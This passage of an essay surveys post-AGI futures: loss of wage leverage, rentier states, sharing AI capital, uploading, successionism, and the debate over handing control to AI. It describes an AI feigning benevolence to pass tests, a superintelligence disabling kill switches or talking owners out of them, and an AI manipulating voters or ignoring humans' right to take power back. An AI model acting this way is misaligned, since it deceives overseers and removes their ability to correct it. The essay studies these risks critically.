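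Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the US economy. As their wages fall, companies have less reason to make things for people and more reason to build data centres and power stations for other companies. In a mild case, people remain comfortable but most economic activity has nothing to do with them. In a severe case, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, and the supply chains that produce food and other necessities shrink. Widespread ownership of capital would counter much of this, because people could spend dividends as they now spend wages.

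Dividends would do less to protect people from changes in culture. In the past, ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. If AIs can create and spread ideas without human help, ideas that harm people might last much longer. An early and fairly harmless case is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about it entered the training data of later models, and users can now easily bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. A culture shaped largely by machines might also lead people to sell their shares cheaply, or to vote for politicians who would weaken their rights as owners.

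The most serious problem for owners is that they depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Machines could replace the police and soldiers who might refuse a ruler's orders, and a government that also collected its taxes from AI companies would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. If citizens then relied on the government to distribute the profits of AI, it would have economic power over them, and they would have little leverage in return. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to correct the economy in this way merely shifts the burden onto the state.

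The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which would be unusual in history. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation that machines will replace everyone could cause upheaval before machines are capable of replacing everyone. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

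His objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible, but it does not make property safer, because people who have lost their wages might want to seize capital from those who still own it. Resistance also works best while people are still needed, since a strike cannot stop a factory that runs without workers.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money from sources other than their people's work, usually oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could put every government in this position. A state that taxes its workers gains from good schools, roads and courts because they make the workers more productive, while a state that lives on oil gains much less from them. Many resource-rich countries have therefore grown slowly and stayed poor, a pattern economists call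 the resource curse.

Drago and Laine think the curse of AI would be stronger than the curse of oil. Rulers of oil states have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, but AI does not run out. Oil states also still need people to run the wells, the army and the government offices, while AI and robots might eventually do all of these jobs.

Oil states differ widely, however. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers provide welfare when they fear a revolt. If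 so, Oman's record offers little reassurance, because a ruler with machine police would have much less reason to fear one.

Norway is the most hopeful case. Its government gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and has put much of its oil income into an investment fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Spending 3 per cent of the fund each year would give every Norwegian about $9,000 in cash or services. Norwegians have become rich from a resource that most of them do nothing to produce, and the country is still a democracy.

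*Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse* mentions the usual explanation, which is that Norway had well-developed political institutions before it exported oil. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic avoided the harm. This suggests that countries should strengthen their institutions before AI replaces workers, since it may be too late afterwards.

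But Norway shows only that a good government can handle a large oil income while it still depends on its citizens, not that a democracy can survive once it no longer needs them. Norwegians still do most of the country's work, pay most of its non-oil taxes and serve in its army, and a government that mistreated them would put all of that at risk.

The resource curse is also disputed. Most published studies of its political effects report a curse, but substantial studies find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or even a benefit. The curse may have begun only when oil prices rose sharply in the 1970s. In the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one commenter objected that Norway and the Congo, which is also rich in resources but very poor, differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove anything about institutions. Another thought a coup or AI propaganda was much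 more likely to disempower people than slow economic pressure. Drago and Laine argued that such pressure can work quickly in a crisis, and that coups become easier once people have lost their economic role.

The evidence from oil states therefore suggests that governments will be tempted, but not that all of them will give in. Rich democracies already spend heavily on people who do little paid work, especially the elderly. That support might continue, though today's pensioners have children and grandchildren who vote and whose work the state still needs.

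### Different ways of sharing the capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces the income. It leaves aside how governments would raise the money.

| Proposal | What people receive | What they could do if it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Vote for a government that would restore them |
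| Universal basic services | Free housing, food, health care and so on | Vote for a government that would restore them |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Cash or services paid for by capital that the state owns | Vote for a government that would use the fund's power as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, with dividends | Go to court, or use their votes as shareholders |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment that they can direct or shut down | Stop production |

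A basic income is simple and lets people spend the money as they like, but they depend entirely on the state to keep paying it. A sovereign fund gives the state a say in companies and a share of their profits, even if the companies move abroad. If people own the shares themselves, the dividends do not have to pass through the state. A fund may still give people more power in some ways, because a government with 30 per cent of a company's shares can influence it far more easily than millions of separate shareholders.

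Governments could also hand out cash and leave people to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why this might not be enough. People might save too little, because they are used to living on wages or trust that the payments will continue. Widespread ownership may protect everyone by making it harder for a few owners to dominate politics, so each person who buys shares also benefits others. And the state may be able to invest more cheaply than individuals, especially in private companies.

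Trammell and Ho use the kill switch, an extreme proposal, mainly to illustrate what direct control would mean. It would give owners something like the power that workers now have when they strike. But people who depended on the machines for food could not keep them switched off for long. A superhuman AI might also find a way to disable the switches, or talk the owners out of using them.

All of these schemes need initial funding. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* considers measures for the United Kingdom that include a tax on robots, a tax on digital services and incentives to keep computing power in the country. The combination that raises the most money brings in about 5.2 per cent of output and builds up a public fund worth more than three years of output. If such a fund earned 4 per cent a year, it would bring in about 12 per cent of output, a useful income but far from the whole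 economy.

The timing of a tax may matter as much as its rate. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (the unit of text a model processes), argues that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. However, a country that acts alone risks driving AI companies to its rivals, and Drago and Laine expect fear of this to discourage generous payments.

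### Shares without control

Owning most of a company does not always mean controlling it. Suppose the founders hold 10 per cent of the shares, with ten votes per share, and the public holds the other 90 per cent, with one vote per share. For every 100 shares, the founders have 100 votes and the public has 90. The public would receive 90 per cent of the dividends but could lose every vote, including a vote on whether to pay dividends. A government could therefore give every citizen shares in AI companies without changing who controls them.

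Ordinary voting shares may not give people much control either. Managers know far more about a company than its investors do, and they care more about it than someone who owns a tiny part of hundreds of companies. Shareholders can usually prevent only the worst abuses. If AIs ran the company, the gap between managers and shareholders would be much wider, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely supervise work done so fast and on such a scale. Shareholders could ask other AIs to check the work, but would then have to trust those AIs.

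People might therefore lose control of the economy long before they lost legal ownership of it. They would still receive money for as long as the managers chose to pay it or a court forced them to.

### Property under a singleton

A singleton could solve some of these problems. A tax on fast-growing AI wealth, like Bostrom's tax on lean minds, would be easier to maintain without rival states. A singleton could use such a tax to hold the human share at 90 per cent, or at any other level, indefinitely. It could also guarantee that no AI outbid people for the land and energy they needed.

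The same power would leave owners with nobody else to turn to. Today, people who distrust their government can sometimes move their money abroad, and a government that seizes foreigners' assets risks retaliation. Under a singleton, there would be no foreign country to move money to and no other power to retaliate. Drago and Laine make this point about any single actor that takes over the world, writing that "there is no recourse" if it is corrupt or becomes corrupt when power changes hands.

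A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, controls taxation and the allocation of territory, so it decides who owns what. It could honour all existing claims to shares and land indefinitely, or cancel them at any time. Property rights could still protect people from one another if the singleton enforced them, but they could protect people from the singleton only if something bound it to respect them, such as its own goals or a division of power that no part of it could undo.

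## Merging with machines or being replaced by them

People who own machines more capable than themselves may not be able to control them. Kurzweil expects people to avoid this problem by merging with the machines, which would leave no separate group of superior beings to fear. The merger would include people now alive only if they survived it as themselves. Successionists do not require anyone to survive, because they think it would be acceptable or good for worthy machines to replace humanity.

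### Ways of joining a machine

Kurzweil says human culture became possible when evolution enlarged the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, but that the skull leaves little room for more growth. He expects tiny devices to connect the neocortex to virtual neurons in the cloud during the 2030s. People could then keep adding virtual neurons, much as they now buy more storage for a phone, and would grow more capable along with the machines.

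Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, thinks humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, Axios' *Elon Musk* reports. According to Teslarati, he told a summit in Dubai that merging depends mostly on bandwidth, the speed of the connection between a brain and its digital counterpart. The first person to receive a Neuralink implant, in 2024, moved a cursor by thought. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million neurons in a human brain.

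A faster connection between brain and computer would speed up communication but not human thought. Suppose a task takes a person an hour of thinking and ten minutes of typing. A perfect implant would save the ten minutes, but the thinking would still take an hour, which would hold up a machine that could do the whole task in a second.

Replacing the brain itself would remove that limit too. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagines a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that behaves just like it. The patient can switch between the tissue and the program, and if they notice no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. By the end the skull is empty and the patient's mind runs on a computer.

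Engineers might instead upload a mind from a single scan, probably of a preserved brain cut into very thin slices. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also does not show how each cell behaves.

Some AI executives take uploading seriously. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) notes that Altman has signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains so someone can digitise them later. Amodei has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations, though he also sees risks in them.

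### Whether an upload would be the same person

Chalmers thinks an upload that behaved like a person would probably be conscious too. He imagines engineers replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If chips could not support consciousness, it would have to either vanish at one particular chip or fade while the person sincerely went on reporting bright colours and sharp pains. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the person would probably stay conscious. Those who think consciousness depends on living tissue can reply that the chips would produce the same reports whether or not anyone felt anything.

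Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was scanned. Chalmers imagines that engineers scan a man called Dave without harming him and run the copy, DigiDave, on a computer. Dave is still alive, so DigiDave seems to be a different person. If the scan had destroyed Dave's brain, DigiDave would be exactly the same, and it is hard to see how Dave's death could turn DigiDave into Dave. On this reasoning, a destructive scan kills the original person and creates a copy.

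Gradual replacement suggests the opposite. If engineers replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with digital parts and he wakes up feeling the same, few people would say he has died. The same seems true when they replace another 1 per cent a month later, and after 100 months the fully digital Dave should still be Dave. But engineers could do the same in 100 seconds, and it is unclear why the speed should matter. A fast enough replacement is hardly different from a destructive scan, so at least one of the two arguments must be wrong.

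The mistake may lie in adding up the small steps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but taking all of them does. If survival came in degrees and each operation preserved 99 per cent of it, only about 37 per cent would be left after 100 operations. Someone could also reassemble the tissue the surgeons removed into a living brain. There would then be two candidates for being Dave, and one of them would have all his original neurons.

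Duplicates are a problem for any view on which a copy is the original person. If two copies of Dave are both Dave, they must be the same person as each other, yet they can lead separate lives and disagree. Some philosophers answer that a copy is Dave only if it has no rival, but then Dave's survival could depend on whether a technician in another city had started a second copy.

Derek Parfit drew a different lesson from such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that strict identity matters much less than whether someone carries on a person's memories, character and intentions. Kurzweil is close to this view when he compares himself to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks, which lasts although the water keeps changing. But he admits that a copy made while he was still alive would not seem to be him.

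Chalmers regards gradual uploading as the safest kind and is less sure that a person would survive the others. Nobody could settle the question by trying it, because an upload with the person's memories would report having survived whether or not the person had. A society of uploads might eventually find the question silly, but that would be weak evidence of survival, since the people who worried most about it would have refused to upload.

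### How much the brain would still do

Someone who kept their brain and added artificial neurons would avoid most of these puzzles at first. But if the artificial part began with the same capacity as the brain and doubled every year, the brain would do only about 0.1 per cent of the thinking after ten years.

A person who merged with AI might do only a small share of the thinking and still control the rest. Musk calls an effective merger with AI the best case, in remarks collected by organism.earth, and has compared AI to a third layer of the brain. The older of the two existing layers produces drives such as hunger and fear, and the cortex does much of the planning that satisfies them. If the AI layer served the other two in the same way, the person would still decide how to use its intelligence.

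However, the artificial part might learn to change the brain's desires, and the brain would be too slow and simple to check why. This would be the alignment problem within a single person. Competition would make this problem worse. If a brain takes half a second to approve a decision, the machine could make a million decisions in that time, so people who consulted their brains less often would get ahead. Chalmers thinks anyone who wants to match the machines will probably have to give up the biological core entirely.

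An uploaded person could keep up with AI by improving themselves. Ginevra Davis writes in *The Silicon Man* (Arena, 2026) that a digital mind can try out changes on copies of itself, keep those that work and discard the rest. She is writing about AI and calls the process risk-free, but each discarded copy of an upload would be a person who remembered agreeing to the experiment.

### A world of copied workers

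Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which uploads, or "ems" (short for emulations), do nearly all the work. Employers would copy whoever was best at each job, and Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand people. A thousand people is about one in eight million of those alive today.

Like Bostrom's digital workers, ems would earn little more than it cost to run them. A typical em would think roughly 1,000 times as fast as a human and live through almost three years in a day. Many would be copies made for a single task, and would end or retire to a slower speed once it was done. Hanson suggests that ems might see ending as something like forgetting an evening. Ems who could not see it that way would presumably get less work, and competition would also select against minds that valued leisure.

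Ordinary humans would stay outside the crowded em cities and live off what they owned. They would start with almost all the capital, and Hanson thinks the em economy might double about every month. An investment of $10,000 growing at that rate would be worth about $41 million after a year. As in his 2001 model, people with savings would grow rich, but anyone without savings would depend on relatives, charity or the state.

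The humans' comfortable retirement might be short, because Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two before another change of similar size. He does not claim to know what would happen to humans after that. A typical em would experience those two years as two thousand, which is plenty of time for laws and attitudes to human property to change.

Hanson assumed that engineers would learn to copy brains before they could build equally capable AI in other ways. But AI already does skilled work, and nobody has uploaded a human yet. If AI stays ahead, ordinary people could still end up at the margin, as he describes, but the workers at the centre would be AI systems rather than copies of people.

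### The argument for machine successors

Moravec did not think this would be a great loss. In *Mind Children*, he expected intelligent machines to work for people for a while and then seek their own fortunes, and humanity to fade away like an aged parent. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) quotes a 1987 text in which Moravec looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride" when they call themselves our descendants.

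Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended a similar view against Musk at a party in 2015. He argued that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to the physicist Max Tegmark, whose account appears in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. Page also accused Musk of "speciesism", as Sigal Samuel recounts in the Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*.

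That accusation contains the best argument for successionism. Most people would agree that it is wrong to torture an intelligent alien, so a life can matter without being human. The capacity to feel, think, love and appreciate things seems to be what counts. If machines had more of this capacity than people, a future full of machines could be better than one full of humans, and insisting on humans would be favouritism. People also rarely regret that apes evolved into humans. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* mentions the objection that anyone who approves of that change should also approve of an accurate but much faster simulation of it.

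Some successionists care which machines succeed humanity. Daniel Faggella, the founder of Emerj, thinks the purpose of AI should be to create a "worthy successor". His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future.

Davis sees building superintelligence as a possible purpose for the human species. Carbon compounds can form living things without a designer, but somebody has to build computer chips, so a species like ours had to come first. She accepts that a purpose can be unwelcome, as in the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of people learning that aliens had bred them for food. She thinks superintelligence would be a better purpose because AI learns from almost everything people have written and might discover what really matters. She adds that if nothing really matters, people would lose nothing of value by building it.

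This last step needs more argument. A person's life can matter to them and to their friends even if the universe has no purpose for a machine to discover. A machine could also fully understand why a friendship mattered and have no wish to preserve it. Davis notes that at 17 Yudkowsky believed a superintelligence would find out what was right and want to do it, but that he later changed his mind.

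### What replacement could cost

The successors might not be conscious. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander considers what they would need besides consciousness, such as being distinct individuals and being interested in art. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to study physics, but not to write music.

Suppose a future of machines would be worth ten times as much as a human one if the machines were conscious, and nothing if they were not. Someone who simply multiplied value by probability would choose the machines if the chance of consciousness were 11 per cent, and so accept an 89 per cent chance of a universe in which nobody felt anything.

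Creating new minds without removing the old ones would avoid most of this gamble. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, who defends some forms of successionism, draws an analogy to a forest better than any on Earth. The commenter would be delighted for it to exist and would give up some poorer forests for it, but would not want it to replace them all, because variety is valuable too.

Even a successor that was better than humans would not automatically have the right to replace them. Parents who believe that another child would be happier than the one they have are not entitled to get rid of the first. People may also care especially about their own families. *Why I am not a successionist* defends a preference for a future in which our actual descendants settle the planets, even if they do it more slowly and with less total well-being than machines would.

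The claims of living people would be a weaker objection to replacement if humanity chose to die out gradually. If women had about one child each, every generation would be half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would dwindle to one in 33 generations, or about a thousand years. Nobody would have to die early. But many AI developers expect superintelligence within years, and a replacement soon afterwards would affect people alive now.

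Those people have not agreed to it. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, claims that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by superintelligence or any other digital successor. No survey supports that figure, but successionists have no evidence of consent either. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports overhearing people say that it would be fine if something better replaced all humans, though the view does not seem common. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist quoted in Futurism, also thinks few people believe this, but says those who do hold very influential positions. Samuel met staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at a successionist symposium, though their attendance does not prove that they agreed with successionism.

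*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why the idea might appeal to people who build AI. Someone who fears that their work could end in disaster can ease the tension by deciding that humanity is not worth much. That may explain why some people hold the view, but it does not show that the view is wrong.

Torres, who argued in 2018 for a world run by a friendly superintelligence, now objects to humans merging with machines as well as being replaced by them. Torres complains that the word "successionism" diverts attention from people who reject rule by alien machines but want to become digital beings themselves, which would also end the human species if everyone did it. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres compares this ambition with twentieth-century eugenics, which favoured certain groups within the species. The comparison is fair if someone imposes the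 change on others, but much less fair if people freely choose to upload.

Some people hope that unmodified humans could live alongside their digital relatives. Torres finds this totally implausible, because humans would be useless to them and would take up resources they wanted. As with an AI that could spare Earth some sunlight, coexistence would depend on whether the more powerful side cares at all about the weaker. Uploads who remembered being human, and had parents or friends who chose not to upload, would have more reason to care than most machines.

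### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Musk has long compared humanity to a bootloader, a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In 2014, he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, and in 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appeared they were. On October 5, 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

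Many readers took this as approval of replacement. Torres quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also thought Musk was talking about a successor species. Teslo thinks that Musk, who first became interested in AI as a way to fight Page's successionism, has come to accept the possibility. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) says that the post recasts his earlier warning and that he remains concerned about AI safety.

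The post leaves open what would happen to people afterwards. A bootloader stops running when its job is done, but it usually stays on the computer. Musk may also expect people to be part of the superintelligence that spreads. In November 2025, he predicted that human consciousness could live in Tesla's Optimus robots within 20 years, according to *Elon Musk Says Human Consciousness Could Live Inside Robots Within 20 Years* (Alleyne, 2025). Or he may have meant only that if humanity cannot avoid being a bootloader, it could at least be a successful one. Even if he hopes that humans will survive unchanged, he expects them to be a small minority among minds. Davis reports his estimate that at least 99 per cent of all intelligence will be digital.

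## Whether humans should hand control to a benevolent AI

Many people who would hate to see humanity replaced still think humanity should eventually let AI run the world. A handover is a deliberate transfer of final authority over society from humans to AI. Scott Alexander, who in 2014 wanted to put a Gardener in charge of the universe, defended the idea in *Against Against Handover* in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism because supporters of handover put human interests first, but think aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. The best-known fictional model is the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, where benevolent AI "Minds" run everything and humans live well under their care.

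Nobody has properly measured how many people support a handover. Parekh reports an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of the view that humans should hand over control, and that the view is more common among people in core roles at those companies. This is Teslo's personal estimate, published when she had been in San Francisco for only three weeks. She also found that some people welcome the prospect while others are resigned to it, so the figure is a poor measure of how many want it.

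### What counts as a handover

People can automate a task without handing over authority. A city that lets AI drive its buses still decides where they go and can stop using the AI. People also keep authority when they take an AI's advice, as long as they can refuse it. This is less clear if a minister cannot understand the AI's recommendations and has learned that ignoring them leads to deaths. The minister would still have the right to refuse, but might never dare to use it.

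Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes an intermediate arrangement in which people would rely on AIs to deal with the dangers of powerful AI, but would themselves decide long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth. This would not be a handover if people could still make those decisions once the danger had passed.

People could also lose authority without giving it away, if an AI seized it or institutions gradually stopped relying on them. Forethought counts the gradual loss as a "de facto handoff". An argument for choosing a handover does not justify this gradual loss, because nobody would have chosen it.

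### Alexander's five versions

Alexander calls his five versions Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Kemalism is the doctrine of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The Turkish army later overthrew elected governments that it accused of betraying his principles. Claude is Anthropic's AI. A night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud, and does little else. The table gives the most natural reading of each name and shows whether that version would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition if the AI's authority covered the whole world.

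| Version | What the AI would do | Whether it would be a singleton |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Overrule human governments that break certain basic principles | Probably, if no government could resist it |
| President Claude | Hold an office to which people elect it | Not by itself, if voters could remove it |
| Parliament of Angels | Govern jointly with other AIs | Yes, if their decisions bind everyone and no member can break away |
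| Night Watchman | Prevent violence and leave other matters to people | Unclear, since people might still control taxes and borders |
| God | Arrange the world as it sees fit | Yes |

Like a coup, a handover in one country would create a singleton only if that country went on to dominate the others.

Teslo thinks Alexander favours the last version. He writes that if people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. They could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

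### Why an AI might govern better

Alexander argues that people should let an AI govern if they have verified its alignment. The argument assumes that government exists to serve people, that they should use something else if it would serve them better, and that such an AI would serve them better than human rulers do.

*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that supporters compare governing to driving. Once statistics show that driverless cars are safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If AI drivers could prevent 80 per cent of those deaths, insisting on human drivers would lead to 32,000 avoidable deaths a year. If an AI could also prevent wars and epidemics better than any government, insisting on human rulers might lead to far more.

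Everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and a regulator can count them, but no similar measure can show whether a country should have higher taxes, stricter borders or a state religion. People often disagree about these questions because they want different things, and a ruler could not settle them merely by knowing more.

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful that AI could find out what people ought to want. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he would hand most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AIs that study moral philosophy and change their values as they learn. He thinks that locking in today's human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale. A society that had locked in its values three centuries ago might still have slaves. In Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, his personal estimate is a roughly 60 per cent chance that people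 could in principle build AIs able to find the right answers to important moral questions. He adds that even if AIs fell short, they would probably get closer than humans.

This reason for a handover differs from Alexander's, and the two can conflict. In the comments on Forethought's website, a reader asked why an aligned AI would adopt a morality that differed from ours. Suppose a philosophical AI concluded that the Earth's resources should go to a trillion happy digital minds instead of eight billion people. The AI would have to either act on this conclusion, and so stop serving the people who had put it in charge, or protect the human values that Adelstein fears may be wrong.

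### Checking a ruler's benevolence

Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that an AI was benevolent. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI is pretending to be benevolent. A benevolent AI would pass their tests every time, and a pretender would pass 90 per cent of the time because it can predict what the testers want to see. If the AI passes, the chance that it is pretending falls only to about 18 per cent (0.18/0.98). Similar tests would add little, since a pretender that passes one can probably pass the others. Researchers would need some way to examine the AI's actual goals as well as its behaviour.

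Moral judgement is even harder to test than honesty. One reader posted an AI-written critique of Adelstein's essay. The critique's best point was that a test needs an answer key. Philosophers cannot agree, for example, on whether it is good to create more happy people, so they could not mark an AI's answer to that question right or wrong.

Voters cannot verify a politician's motives either, and they have sometimes been terribly wrong. But courts and elections limit what bad leaders can do, and even dictators need other people's help and eventually die. An AI that took over all the work of government would face none of these limits, so people would need much stronger evidence before trusting it.

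A benevolent AI might also not stay benevolent. Another reader objected that anyone with access to the ruling AI's mind could rewrite it, and would then control every institution at once. Adelstein replied that AIs controlled by corporations or states would presumably not be virtuous, and that he wants to hand control only to virtuous ones. The reader answered that a company could make its AI virtuous, wait for the handover and then take control. If the chance of this were only 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 63 per cent over 1,000 years.

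Giving AIs the vote would have a similar weakness. In a country with 100 million human voters, a company that ran 900 million AI citizens would control 90 per cent of the votes if the AIs voted as the company wished.

Adelstein argues that people should hand over control if they have guarantees that the AIs are good, and he stresses this condition. The condition answers the charge of recklessness, but it also means that his argument gives nobody a reason to hand over control until such guarantees exist.

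### Handing over for good

A mistaken handover might be impossible to undo. People could reserve the right to take power back, and an aligned AI would respect that right. But they would need it most if the AI stopped being aligned, and then the AI would have no reason to respect it. Voters could remove President Claude by electing someone else, but an AI much more persuasive than any human opponent might win every election. Observers would find it hard to tell whether it won by governing well or by manipulating voters.

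The permanence of handing over control is a good reason to wait. If a good future would last a million years, a ten-year delay would lose only 0.001 per cent of it. If those ten years of testing cut the chance of a permanent disaster by one percentage point, the expected gain would be about 1,000 times the loss.

Waiting looks worse to someone who cares mainly about people alive now, because roughly 600 million people will die over the next ten years and a benevolent AI might save many of them. Waiting is also dangerous if someone else is about to build a malevolent or indifferent AI. Neither reason requires handing over control permanently, though, because people could let AI develop medicines and defences while keeping the authority to stop it.

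### Consent and self-rule

Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or where most of humanity would have agreed to it. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) writes that handover is "extremely unpopular" with the public. The writer Jack Despain Zhou declares "I do not consent" in his essay against handover, *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026).

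A referendum might not justify handing permanent control to a benevolent AI. If 60 per cent of the world voted for the handover, more than three billion people would be permanently ruled by an AI they had rejected. Future generations would have had no vote. Ordinary elections also bind people who lost or were too young to vote, but those people can later change the government. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can rightly sell themselves into slavery, because freedom does not include the freedom to give up being free. If he was right, even a unanimous vote might not justify an irreversible handover.

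One reply is that most people have almost no political power now. A reader on Forethought's site pointed out that people with no say over the state can still be free in their own lives, and might be freer under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius" than they are now. This is a fair point about individuals, since a single voter almost never decides a national election. But voters together can dismiss a government, and governments behave differently because they know it. A handover would take away this shared power even if it left everyone's private life untouched.

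Besides objecting to the lack of a vote, Zhou thinks perfect alignment is impossible, because every person and group is a coalition of competing wills, with no single set of human wishes for an AI to carry out. Conflict between these wills is often productive, and a permanent peace would create permanent losers, who would be right to resist. He concludes that nobody should hold absolute power, however good their intentions.

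His argument is strongest against the version that Alexander calls God, because an AI that arranged everything would have to decide who lost. A Night Watchman could leave people to settle most conflicts themselves and only forbid violence. But even a ban on violence favours some people over others, because it protects whoever already owns the land, including owners whose ancestors took it by force.

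Self-rule may be worth having even if it produces worse decisions. Parents often let grown children make choices the parents could have made better. Another reader quoted the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, who wrote of a marsh pheasant that has to walk ten steps for a bite of food and a hundred for a drink, but would not want to live in a cage, even if treated like a king. It is less clear how much worse the decisions could get before self-rule stopped being worth it. Many people would accept a slightly poorer country to govern themselves, but few would accept a nuclear war. This suggests handing over some decisions and keeping others, a much more limited handover than in Alexander's last version.

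### Whether opponents have an alternative

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that handing control to AI is not a good solution. But he thinks that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of is at least as bad or too unstable to last. He believes most AI companies know that people do not want a handover but have nothing better to offer, so they have no plan.

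The instability comes from competition. Suppose ten powers all keep humans in charge, but each has a 2 per cent chance every year of handing control to its AI to get ahead. The chance that all ten still have humans in charge after 20 years is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. If the first to hand over control gained a large advantage, the others would have to follow or fall behind. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who thinks that handoff is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals.

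The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes an alternative in which people use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones, and people would stay in charge of both. Mowshowitz praises Barak for admitting that the world is not on course for this. The plan would require limiting the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to do.

OpenAI has proposed a different kind of limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). AI labs would agree on how smart superintelligence may become and would need safeguards in place before each further step. This might keep AI within the range that people can supervise, but every leading developer would have to comply, including those that expected to win a race.

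In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball objected to what he calls the AI industry's "silent consensus" that control of society is bound to pass from people to machines. He said people accept this mainly because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (the fullest report of the talk is The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). He argued that anyone who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to have caused far more unemployment than it has. That is evidence that institutions change more slowly than technology, but only weak evidence that they will stay in human hands, because in Hanson's model, too, workers do well until machines can do nearly everything. Ball himself accepted that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones, many basic principles of liberalism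 might have to go. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on the lecture, he notes that he speaks for himself and not for OpenAI.

If Mowshowitz is right, his argument supports not building superintelligence at least as much as it supports a handover. Which conclusion people draw depends on whether they think they can stop building it. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he did not prefer handover but saw no other option after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". He added that handover was still much better than everyone dying. Someone who thought governments could stop superintelligence would not have to choose between handover and everyone dying.

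### The dispute of November 2026

The argument became public on November 25, when Axios published Mills's report on views inside Anthropic. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. She also mentioned an old company slide, revealed during a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

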